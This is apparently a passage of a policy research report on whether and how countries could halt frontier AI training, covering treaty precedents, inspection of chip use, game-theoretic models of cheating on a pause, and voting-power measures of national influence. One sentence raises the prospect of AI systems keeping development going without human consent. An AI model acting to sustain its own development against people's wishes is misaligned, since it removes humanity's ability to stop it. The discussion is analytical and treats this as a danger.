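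The halt had some effect inside the United States. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop paying for all but the smallest tests if the Soviet Union also held back, though it dropped the measure before that autumn's Reykjavik summit. Soviet authorities also let scientists working with an American environmental group set up seismometers near the main test site in Kazakhstan, which weakened the claim that nobody could check whether testing had stopped.

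Popular pressure had more effect a few years later, when a mass movement that began in 1989 helped to close the Kazakh site in 1991. Gorbachev announced another moratorium that October, and Congress imposed one on the United States in 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, eleven years after Gorbachev's first attempt. It has never taken effect, because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. If a country's pledge takes effect only when every named state joins, a single holdout can block it. The ozone protocol avoided this problem by requiring ratification only from countries that together accounted for two thirds of consumption. Even without the test-ban treaty in force, the five oldest nuclear powers held no declared test explosions in the quarter-century after they signed it.

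A country that paused AI training alone might well find that others carried on, as the United States did when Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests. It would also lose more by waiting, because it could expect rivals' systems to pass its own, whereas Soviet warheads still worked during the pause in testing. And no instrument can detect training from another continent the way seismometers can detect a large explosion.

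### The nuclear ban treaty

In 2013, governments without nuclear weapons, encouraged by campaigners, began holding conferences on what the weapons do to people. In July 2017, 122 of them voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all of their allies opposed it and stayed away from the negotiations. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons. Members can leave on twelve months' notice, but not while they are fighting a war.

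Some banks and pension funds cite the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons when they refuse to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons, and its supporters hope the stigma will eventually influence governments too. So far no nuclear-armed state has disarmed because of it. A ban on frontier AI training signed only by countries without frontier developers would have the same defect, since its members would have no such training to stop. But they would have one advantage over the nuclear treaty's members, because AI companies want customers in their countries, while nuclear powers don't need to sell them warheads.

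### A treaty that starts with Washington and Beijing

Even the biological weapons treaty, the fastest of these agreements, took more than two years to get from one country's decision to a text that others could sign. That is a long time in AI, so some researchers have begun drafting agreements in advance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. MIRI is an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. The researchers estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months, and that a pause by the United States and China would probably gain a couple of years if they did not enforce it on anyone else.

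The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI.

The draft treaty would also ban some research, because better methods keep reducing the amount of computing needed for training. If that amount falls threefold each year, then in a little over four years a training run too small to need approval could match one that the treaty would forbid today.

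The United States and China would start as the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, and either could veto any decision. Scher and colleagues expect these two countries to be able to bring in nearly all the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, by imposing sanctions. Countries outside the treaty could not obtain AI chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, treaty members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Other countries in the treaty could propose amendments, but the Council could ignore their proposals and amend the treaty without their consent. Under such a treaty, other countries would get a halt whether or not their people wanted one.

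Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would be hard to leave. A country would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. After leaving, it would still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions for decades if necessary, but they acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

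Finke would make a treaty easier to leave. He notes that none of the eight arms-control and environmental agreements he surveyed sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. He proposes limiting training for five years while a new organisation works out what has to be true before countries can safely relax the limit. If countries couldn't agree by then, they could extend the limit by two years or let it lapse. A member could leave on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a company has built a frontier data centre so far. The notice is short so that members can leave quickly if a country outside the treaty is about to catch up with them. It would also give the remaining members less time to react if one of the two leading powers left.

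### Checking that nobody is training

The Soviet germ programme is the obvious argument for inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because only a handful of companies make the chips. If governments let them in, inspectors could soon start visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave.

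It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A data centre used to answer users' questions could also be used to train a new model. Inspectors could re-run a sample of the recorded work and compare the results, but they would need computers that both sides trusted. They could also limit the flow of data between groups of chips, so that the groups could still serve users but could not train a large model together. Without such limits, many small sites could share a training run, so inspectors might have to watch small sites as well. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of further research, but thought more physical access could often make up for missing technology.

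Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could demand to enter a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the whole Executive Council agreed, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council votes against it. MIRI's draft partly makes up for the veto by protecting whistleblowers and by having China and the United States each run their own intelligence effort.

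### Why warning time shrinks during a pause

Inspectors also have to find cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, shows in *Agreements Have a Clock* why this gets harder the longer a pause lasts. He uses his model to test a plan from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, July 2026). Under the plan, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and restart in 2040.

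In the model, a follower is six months behind a leader when both countries stop making their AI more capable. Both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it starts later, it has more chips and needs less time: 8.6 months after a one-year wait and 5.7 months after two years. The gap between the two countries' declared models stays the same, but by then the leader has less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

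It takes the follower 12 months to make up a six-month lag because it learns a lot from a leader well ahead of it and little from one it has nearly caught. In the earlier delay formula, this corresponds to an average r of 0.5 during the catch-up. Gan calculates that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. But he derives this share from the 12-month figure, which is the AI Futures Project's judgement, so the share is not evidence of how much China learns from the United States.

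Persuading the rival to join matters chiefly because it allows a longer pause. In Gan's main simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. A 12-month pause reduces it to 29 per cent if only the leader pauses and 27 per cent if both do. But the leader falls behind if it pauses alone for longer than 12 months, while a joint pause can last 24 months and reduce the risk to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI somehow ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79 per cent.

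To find out how long an agreement could last, Gan gives each country a score of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both score 1. With these scores, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time reaches 32 per cent. If inspectors would make m discoveries a month on average, and w is the number of months in which a discovery still helps, two conditions must hold:

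- Cheating doesn't pay: m ≥ 0.383/w
- Inspection is worth its price: 27m ≤ 1.5

Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together rather than racing, and each unit of inspection costs an assumed 27. Both conditions can hold only while w, the follower's catch-up time, is at least 6.9 months. It falls to that level after 18.9 months. From then on, enough inspection to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the pause, so neither would agree to pay for it.

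Deterrence in this example is weak even at the start. The most that either country would pay for inspection would give only a 49 per cent chance of discovering, in time, cheating that began on the first day, so a government that insisted on better than even odds would never sign.

The 18.9 months also depends heavily on the inputs, most of which Gan chose for illustration.

| Change to the example | Months in which an agreement can hold |
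|---|---|
| None | 0 to 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 0 to 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 0 to 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 0 to 10.9 |
| The leader's cheating also gets faster as its computing grows | 0 to 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors confirm it | 0 to 25.5 |
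| A race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, as in the simulation | 6.1 to 10.4 |

In the example, a race carries a 40 per cent risk. If the risk were 80 per cent, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower would have nothing to fear from being caught. The threat to restart would become believable only after safety research during the pause had made a race less deadly.

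Gan also assumes that being overtaken, even temporarily, is a decisive loss. Yet in his own simulation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still reach the most advanced AI first. The simulation also has the follower's secret programme advancing as fast as its ordinary one would have, which is hard to imagine with inspectors in every large data centre. A country could use all its chips by throwing the inspectors out, but then its rivals would know at once. If it used only a small hidden stock of chips, it would need longer to catch up.

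The general point still holds despite these objections, because a growing supply of chips makes it quicker to break a pause, whatever the exact date. A treaty could make this slower by limiting chip production as well as chip use. Scher and colleagues note that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this so that people could keep using existing AI. If the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan lets chip production grow, it will need either much cheaper inspection than in Gan's example or countries that fear a race much more but can still believably threaten to restart.

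### What countries without frontier developers can do together

Most countries would have no veto in a bargain between Washington and Beijing. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the larger ones can't regulate how companies create a model, but their markets give them some say over how companies deploy it and what companies must prove about it first.

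Aguirre recounts that 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Hunt, a former British minister, wants Britain to lead the way to an international moratorium, and points out that Britain helped negotiate the treaties on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and land mines. The land-mine treaty is a mixed precedent, since the United States, China and Russia never joined it.

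A declaration places no burden on the companies, but Aguirre also wants countries to shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Leicht thinks such efforts are misguided. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises his view that domestic rules in these countries never restrained frontier development much and now harm the countries by leaving them on a "permanent periphery".

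He is probably right about a country acting alone. A company that earns 2 per cent of its revenue there would sooner leave than stop training. It would have much more to lose if countries that together provided 30 per cent closed their markets on the same day. Those countries could copy the ozone protocol by agreeing that none of them closes its market until enough others have signed. The company might still refuse, because it expects to gain more from the next model than from those customers, or because the US government retaliates on its behalf. People in those countries would then go without the best AI systems while training continued elsewhere.

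## What does influence look like when the outcome is the whole world's AI?

A world halt here means that nobody is training frontier AI. Suppose there are n capable states, and each halts with probability p regardless of what the others do. A world halt requires all of them to halt, so its probability is pⁿ.

One state's influence is the chance that the world halts if that state certainly halts, minus the chance if it certainly continues. If the state halts, the world halts as long as the other n − 1 states do too, which has probability pⁿ⁻¹. If it continues, the chance is zero, so its influence is pⁿ⁻¹. Das and Rezek (2012), in *Voting Power*, propose this kind of subtraction as a general replacement for the many rival measures of voting power. They take the chance of an outcome if a player does everything to ensure it, and subtract the chance if the player does everything to prevent it.

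| Capable states (n) | Chance that each halts (p) | Chance of a world halt | Influence of one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 50% | 3% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 80% | 33% | 0.41 |

If five states each have an independent 80 per cent chance of choosing to halt, the chance of a world halt is 33 per cent. If one state decides to halt, that chance rises to 41 per cent, but if it decides to continue, the chance falls to zero. Most of a state's influence therefore comes from its ability to prevent a halt.

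A state that isn't capable does not appear in the formula, so it has no direct influence, however many of its people want a halt. It can still try to influence the capable states. If its diplomats and customers somehow raised every capable state's chance of halting from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of a world halt would rise from 25 to 36 per cent with two capable states, but only from 3 to 8 per cent with five.

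At present n is probably two. Finke treats the United States as the leader and China as the next closest state. Diffusion will tend to raise n. If the computing needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a state with a hundredth of the computing that went into the leader's last model could train an equally capable one after a little over four years, without buying more chips. It would take longer if a halt also slowed research into better methods. But the frontier stands still during a halt, so states that could never otherwise have kept up may reach it and go further.

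If each capable state is 80 per cent likely to halt, one state's influence is 0.8 when there are two such states and 0.13 when there are ten. For a world halt to have an even chance, each state must be 71 per cent likely to halt if there are two, and 93 per cent likely if there are ten.

### The power to prevent a halt and the power to start one

The American sociologist James Coleman thought that a single score for each voter mixed up different kinds of power. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman 1968, published more widely in 1971) separated a member's power to prevent action from its power to initiate action, and both from the power of the whole group to act. Coleman also rejected the idea, common in game theory, that voters bargain over shares of a prize. Most collective decisions lead to an action whose consequences nobody can divide up, and a world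 halt would be one of these.

*The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech 2002) gives the formulas, which are based on the 2ⁿ possible combinations of yes and no votes among n members. Here w is the number of combinations that lead to action, and h is the number of those in which a given member could undo the action by changing its vote.

- The group's power to act is w/2ⁿ.
- A member's power to prevent action is h/w.
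- A member's power to initiate action is h/(2ⁿ − w).

Five capable states have 32 combinations of halting and continuing. Only one is a world halt (w = 1), and in that combination any state could undo the halt (h = 1). The group's power to act is therefore 1/32. Each state's power to prevent a halt is 1, the maximum. Its power to initiate one is 1/31, because only one of the 31 combinations without a world halt would become a world halt if that state changed its mind. With two capable states, the power to prevent is still 1, the power to initiate is 1/3 and the power to act is 1/4.

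Leech also shows that the Banzhaf index, the best-known measure of voting power, is the harmonic mean of a member's powers to prevent and to initiate. The index is the chance that a member's vote decides the result. When the power to prevent is 1 and the power to initiate is 1/31, the index is 1/16, the same as pⁿ⁻¹ when p is 50 per cent. On its own, the 1/16 makes each state look weak, even though each can certainly block a halt.

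The scores reverse if the action is to continue training. One state can do that alone, so its power to initiate is 1 and its power to prevent is 1/31. Leech gives two everyday examples with the same structure. Any one person can set off a fire alarm, and any one farmer can pollute a stream that runs past several farms, while cleaning it up would probably take a majority. Coleman thought this was why communities find public nuisances so hard to restrain. He also found that the voting rules of the United Nations Security Council left it "nearly immobilized" from the start, and that enlarging the Council weakened it further. Diffusion weakens the group of capable states in much the same way, but faster, because every new capable state has a veto, whereas the Council's extra members got none. Each new state halves the group's power to act.

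Coleman's formulas treat every combination of choices as equally likely. That makes sense for a constitution, where the question is what the rules permit. But a halt to AI needs every capable state because any of them can train AI alone, not because they agreed to a unanimity rule. Das and Rezek rewrite the measures as probabilities, which lets an analyst use real estimates of what states will do where these exist. If each of five states is 80 per cent likely to halt, each state's power to prevent a halt stays at 1 and its power to initiate one rises from 0.03 to 0.12.

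These scores measure the influence of states, and a state's people may have much less. Leech describes how Coleman later measured the power of people who act through an institution, multiplying a person's power inside the institution by the institution's power in the wider society. The same method can be applied to a national public. Suppose a change in public mood raises the chance that a government halts from 20 to 70 per cent, a difference of 0.5. If the other capable states are each 50 per cent likely to halt, the public's influence over a world halt is 0.25 with two capable states in total and 0.03 with five.

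### Mistakes among governments that want the same thing

One account of where p might come from assumes, very generously, that every government cares only about the good of the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. Even if the step is harmful, somebody may overrate it enough to go ahead, and this becomes more likely as the group grows.

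Suppose the step is continuing to train frontier AI, its true value to the world is −1, and governments' estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 1. Each government then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that it should continue. The chance that at least one does is 29 per cent with two governments, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. In the earlier formula, p is 84 per cent, so five well-meaning governments achieve a world halt only 42 per cent of the time.

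Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same curse arises when an action needs everybody and any one member can block it. Their examples are treaties that every signatory must ratify, and the Norse story in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. A world halt needs everybody, so the curse makes it less likely. The need for unanimity also makes a mistaken halt rare. If continuing were worth +1 instead of −1, all five governments would have to misjudge its value as negative to stop the world's AI, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

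Governments that understood the problem could correct for it. If a government is about to continue alone, all the others have considered the same question and decided to stop, which suggests that its own estimate is too high. Under the paper's assumptions, each of four governments should continue only if it puts the value above 1, rather than above zero. When the true value is −1, this cuts the chance of a wrong decision to continue from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. A majority vote that everybody obeyed would do even better, since at least three of the five governments in the example would vote for a halt 97 per cent of the time. Similarly, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls it a mistake to think that the curse afflicts agents regardless of how they reason.

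A law inside one country doesn't remove the problem, because even if every company obeyed its own government, the curse would operate among governments. The government most optimistic about AI would be the most likely to allow it. The states still able to build frontier AI may also be an unusually optimistic group. Bostrom and colleagues note that some agents are unable to act only because they judged the project unwise long ago and never developed the means. A state that gave up on frontier AI for this reason is no longer counted in n, and p no longer reflects its caution.

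There has been at least one voluntary halt of this kind. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different sources) until they could discuss the risks. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. But the scientists mostly worked in one country, and they expected the pause to be temporary. Governments that distrust each other are unlikely to cooperate as reliably.

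The historical record doesn't always support conformity either. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from people whom most of their contemporaries would have voted down, and that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among people with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against their paper. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars of earlier ages may have deferred to authority so much that more defiance did good. Neither answer establishes that a lone state would be wrong to continue with AI. Their model doesn't establish this either, because it assumes that a project is harmful and calculates how often it would go ahead anyway.

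Besides making honest mistakes, real governments have selfish reasons to continue, so their p is probably lower than the model would give. They also watch each other, which the model leaves out.

### When one state's halt changes the others' minds

If states react to each other, one state's influence is the chance that all the others halt, given that it has halted. The formula pⁿ⁻¹ is wrong in this case.

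Suppose there are two capable states, A and B, and B would halt with a probability of 50 per cent if it ignored A. If A's example reassures B and raises that to 80 per cent, A's influence is 0.8. If A's halt tempts B to take the lead and lowers B's chance of halting to 10 per cent, A's influence is 0.1. With the same companies and the same rival, A may therefore have eight times as much influence in one case as in the other. Which case applies depends on whether B sees the situation as a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma.

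States can also move together because the same events affect them all. A serious accident might frighten every government, and a medical breakthrough might encourage them all. Das and Rezek recount that the mathematician Philip Straffin modelled this by letting all voters share one probability of voting yes, without fixing its value. If every value from zero to 100 per cent is equally likely, five capable states have a 1 in 6 chance of a world halt, and each has an influence of 1/5. If each state in effect tosses its own coin, the chance of a halt is 1/32 and each state's influence is 1/16. Shared moods therefore make unanimity much more likely, whether to halt or to continue.

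*Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) drops the usual assumption that any set of voters can combine with equal ease, and gives less weight to coalitions with more internal friction. This is discouraging for a worldwide AI halt, because every coalition that can produce one must include both the United States and China, whose mutual distrust is the main source of friction. Better relations among the other states would help little while that distrust lasted.

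### Separately weak, jointly decisive

Suppose all five capable states are certain to continue training. If the people of one country change their minds and their government obeys, training still goes on in the other four, so each people's separate influence over whether the world halts is zero. If the people of all five change their minds and their governments obey, training stops everywhere, so their joint influence is 1, the highest possible score.

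The gap is smaller in less extreme cases, but it doesn't go away. If five states are each 50 per cent likely to halt and one of them moves to 80 per cent, the chance of a world halt rises by about 2 percentage points. Five such gains add up to a little over 9 points. But if all five move to 80 per cent together, the chance rises by nearly 30 points, from 3 to 33 per cent. The other 20 points appear only when the changes happen together, because each state's halt is worth more when the others are more likely to halt too.

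Adding up the influence of countries therefore doesn't give humanity's influence. In the first table, the separate influences of five states sum to 0.31 at 50 per cent and 2.05 at 80 per cent, but their joint influence is 1 in both cases. Felsenthal and Machover, in a history of the subject also called *Voting Power*, complain that earlier researchers wrongly treated influence as something that people add up and share out, like money. That mistake would be especially misleading here, because somebody who found that each country's wish counted for almost nothing might conclude that people in general had lost control of AI, even though a common wish would settle the matter.

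### Which coalitions can secure a halt?

We can also look at what a group of states could bring about if it were determined to, without assigning probabilities to what states might do. Moulin and Peleg (1982), in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, describe a committee by its effectivity function. For each coalition, this function lists the sets of outcomes within which the coalition can force the final result, whatever everyone else does.

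Suppose only the United States and China are capable of training AI. There are four possible outcomes: both train, only the United States trains, only China trains, or neither does. By halting, the United States can force the result to be either "only China trains" or "neither trains", but it can't choose which. China can likewise force the result to be either "only the United States trains" or "neither trains". If both halt, the result must be "neither trains", the only outcome the two pairs share. *Decomposable Effectivity Functions* (Otten, Borm and colleagues, 1995) calls this property superadditivity. Two separate coalitions can combine what each can force, and together they may secure an outcome that neither could secure alone.

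Five capable states can each train or halt, which gives 32 possible outcomes. The first state to halt rules out half of them, and the next rules out half of what is left. After four halts two outcomes remain, and in one of them the fifth state is still training. A world halt can be guaranteed only by all five together, and any one of them can prevent it by training. The other 188 members of the United Nations, even acting together, cannot guarantee either result by their own decisions about training.

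"Whatever everybody else does" is a demanding condition. Countries that threaten trade sanctions may well persuade a holdout to stop, but they haven't secured the outcome, because the holdout could still refuse. If the United States and China could reliably use the military measures in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues against every other capable state, however, those two would be enough to secure a halt even with n at five, and the wishes of people elsewhere would not directly affect it. Countries that supply chipmaking machines and advanced chips have a weaker power of the same sort. They may be able to force the result into "halt or slow progress", and so rule out fast progress, until somebody finds a substitute.

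Otten and colleagues assume in their definition that all the voters together can force any outcome they like. Complete joint influence over AI therefore means only that AI remains an ordinary human activity, which ends if everybody who does it stops. That influence would become incomplete if governments or companies no longer needed anybody's consent to continue, or if AI systems could keep development going without people. Such a loss would be far more serious than a decline in one country's influence, and no poll in a single country could detect it.

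### Disagreement or failed cooperation?

Training may continue because many people want it to, or because no country dares to stop first even though nearly everybody wants a world halt. The data centres look the same either way, and in both cases each country acting alone may have very little influence.

Effectivity functions help tell them apart. In Moulin and Peleg's paper, an outcome is in the "core" if no coalition can force something that all its members like better. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, both countries score 6 if they halt together and 5 if they both continue. If only one continues, it scores 7 and the other scores 3. "Both continue" is not in the core, because the two countries together can force a joint halt and score 6 each. The lone halts are not in the core either, because the country that stopped would do better by training again, whatever its rival did. A joint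 halt is in the core, because a country that resumed training would score 7 if its rival stayed halted but only 5 if the rival resumed too, so it can't guarantee itself an improvement. The joint halt is also the only outcome in the core of the trust game.

Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma will both continue training AI if neither can bind itself. As Otten and colleagues say, the core is meant for situations in which people behave cooperatively. It identifies what the countries could agree on if they could rely on each other, which inspections and treaties try to make possible. If the actual outcome lies outside the core because states cannot rely on each other, cooperation has failed. The two sides disagree, however, if some people prefer continued training to any halt on offer and making their state stop would leave them worse off by their own lights.

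Only failed cooperation shows that outcomes have stopped following human wishes. If most Americans want frontier training to go on, and it goes on, then somebody's wishes are deciding the matter, even if most of the world would have chosen otherwise. If nine tenths of people in every capable state want a joint halt and training goes on anyway, hardly anybody is getting what they want. (Officials may also ignore their own voters. That is a failure of representation at home, and it can occur without any foreign competition.)

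The "Trust" world that Roussel and colleagues describe is a case of failed cooperation. But their model could not easily represent disagreement, because its states keep building superintelligence during a pause. Each has the same chance of winning as in a race, without the danger, so a joint pause is always better for both than a joint race.

A halt that left the world without superintelligence would forgo its benefits. Suppose that outcome is worth zero, the two states are equally likely to win a race, and the winner takes everything, which is worth 1. If racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a joint race is worth 0.425 − 0.15C to each state, where C is how bad a catastrophe would be. A government that puts C at 2 values the race at about 0.13 and prefers it to the halt, while one that puts C at 4 values it at about −0.18 and prefers the halt. Better inspections would not resolve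 this disagreement, because it is about how bad a catastrophe would be rather than about trust.

A single country that refuses to halt can make the two explanations hard to separate. Suppose five capable states have equal populations. In four of them, 90 per cent of people want a world halt, and in the fifth, 51 per cent want training to continue. If every government follows its majority, the world doesn't halt, although only about 18 per cent of people across the five states wanted that. This is disagreement rather than failed cooperation, because the fifth state's majority gets what it wants, but a small minority prevailed only because one state could veto the halt.

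Polls could show which explanation applies if they asked people in every capable state about a halt that all capable states would observe. So far, more Americans favour a pause than oppose one, though supporters are not a secure majority, and no published survey has asked people in China about one. Continued training in 2026 is therefore weak evidence either that AI has escaped people's wishes or that people are content.

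### Halts that only partly work

The formulas count a world halt as successful only if all five states halt. That is too strict if one state is so far behind that it would take years to do anything dangerous. Suppose instead that the world is safe enough when at least four of the five halt. If each combination of choices is equally likely, the chance of success rises from 3 to 19 per cent. Each state's influence rises from 1/16 to 1/4, because it now decides the result whenever exactly three of the others halt. In Coleman's terms, its power to prevent a halt falls from 1 to 2/3, so it no longer has a veto, and its power to initiate one rises from 1/31 to 2/13.

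Whether the world can tolerate a straggler depends on how fast it would catch up. In Gan's example, the straggler catches up in 12 months, or in 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. The others would therefore have some time to react to a straggler, but very little if it had plenty of computing power.

The outcome can also be how long AI is delayed. By the earlier delay formula, the United States has a good deal of influence over the world's frontier even when no other country follows it, while China has a little and most other countries have almost none. Whether the American public's influence over the world's AI seems real therefore depends on what someone values. It will to someone who thinks every month is valuable for safety research, but as long as China continues, it will seem close to zero to someone who cares only whether superintelligence ever arrives.

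Influence on a graded outcome can have the opposite of its intended effect. In Gan's simulations, a monthly ceiling on risk that binds only the leader lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the world's overall chance of one. The ceiling slows the leader late in the period, when both countries' systems are already very capable, which gives the follower time to catch up. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole period avoids this problem. These results come from invented inputs and concern slowdowns rather than halts, but they are a reason not to assume that a cautious country's influence always makes the world more cautious.

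### Compared with what?

Uruguay's people have no direct influence over whether the world halts frontier AI. They also had none over whether the superpowers tested nuclear weapons in the 1980s. An influence score of zero therefore can't show that Uruguayans have lost anything. Whether they have depends on the baseline used for comparison.

The most natural comparison is with an earlier date. Suppose the number of capable states rises from two to five, and each has a 50 per cent chance of halting, before and after the rise. American and Chinese influence each fall from 0.5 to 0.06. Influence in the three new capable states rises from zero to 0.06, Uruguay's stays at zero, and joint influence stays at 1. An index of disempowerment based on the American figure would show a loss of seven eighths, though no AI system had taken over any decision from a person. The whole loss would come from three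 more states gaining the ability to train AI.

A country's influence, like decisiveness in Barry's sense, can change when other countries change their minds, even if n stays the same. If China's chance of halting rose from 50 to 80 per cent, American influence would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 without any change in America. A comparison across years should therefore hold the other countries' probabilities fixed, or at least report them separately.

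Another possible baseline is the same country's influence over another worldwide outcome. On ozone, for example, Uruguay could join a treaty that restricted trade with countries outside it, adding slightly to the pressure on them. If small countries could apply the same pressure over AI but it no longer worked, that would be a sign that they had lost influence. But ozone was an unusually favourable case, and a comparison with nuclear weapons would make almost any influence over AI look substantial.

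An equal share of influence for every person is a standard of justice that might seem fairer, but it doesn't describe how much influence people used to have. Uruguayans had less than an equal share long before anyone trained a large model.

Countries' joint influence over time is a better guide to whether people are gradually losing control to AI than any country's separate score. Researchers could compare what would have happened if the whole world had changed its mind about AI ten years ago with what would happen if it did so today. They could ask how many governments would have to act, how long it would take to stop the last training run, and whether anyone could keep one going against everyone else's wishes. If the answers got worse while the number of countries with AI stayed the same, that would suggest a cause other than the spread of AI to more countries.

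## What does influence look like when only the country itself is counted?

A within-borders measure shows how closely AI development and use inside a country follow the wishes of the people who live there. If they want AI out of the courts and their courts stop using it, the country scores well, even if courts in other countries keep using it.

Scoring a country still requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened if its people had wanted something else. Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of banning AI in courts if most people approve of its use there, and a 60 per cent chance if most people oppose it. Suppose also that a ban would end only 80 per cent of the use, because some judges would quietly continue with private accounts. The expected reduction in use is then 8 per cent if most people approve and 48 per cent if most people oppose it, so their influence is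 40 percentage points, or 0.4.

This score combines politics (how much public opinion changes the chance of a ban) with enforcement (how much AI use a ban stops). A dictatorship with good inspectors could remove AI from nearly every courtroom and still score zero if it ignored public opinion.

### Why count only what happens at home?

One reason to count only the country itself is that its legal authority is limited. A parliament can tell its own hospitals what software to use, but it can't tell foreign ones. Judging it by the whole world's AI would fault it for not doing something it has no power to do. However, governments also use treaties and sanctions to change what happens abroad, so the limits of their authority are a good reason to count what happens at home but a weaker reason to leave out everything else.

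Another reason is that events at home are easier to observe. Nobody has measured how fast Chinese companies would advance after an American halt. Inside a country, researchers can count permits, survey hospitals and compare the results with those of similar countries that didn't halt. They still have to estimate what the government would have done if its voters had wanted the opposite.

The within-borders measure also doesn't lower a country's score for choices other countries make. A public's influence over the world's AI depends heavily on whether rivals follow its halt or take advantage of it. But two countries that pass the same ban with the same popular support get the same within-borders score, whatever their rivals do.

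### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. The episode is weak evidence about popular influence, because the regulator was applying privacy law and nobody had asked Italians what they wanted, but it is more useful as evidence of what a ban can stop.

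The block cut off ChatGPT for anyone with an ordinary Italian internet connection. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, kept working. ChatGPT also kept working for people with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) estimates that Italian Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day of the block. The number of Italians who used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. These figures show that many people looked for a way round the block, but they don't measure how many succeeded.

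Kreitmeir and Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, also reported that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The figure covers only releases of finished software on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4 per cent of them made a release on a given day, and the block reduced that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

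The two economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which no longer reports the halving. It compares more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after it. Overall, the Italians were as likely as before to produce code on a given day, but they became less likely to close an issue (a logged bug or request), by about 0.45 percentage points against an average of 1.4 per cent.

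Less experienced Italian programmers did better without ChatGPT. In the first two working days they were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of the changes they suggested. ChatGPT may have been giving them faulty code whose errors they couldn't spot. Kreitmeir and Raschky also consider whether it had simply been distracting them.

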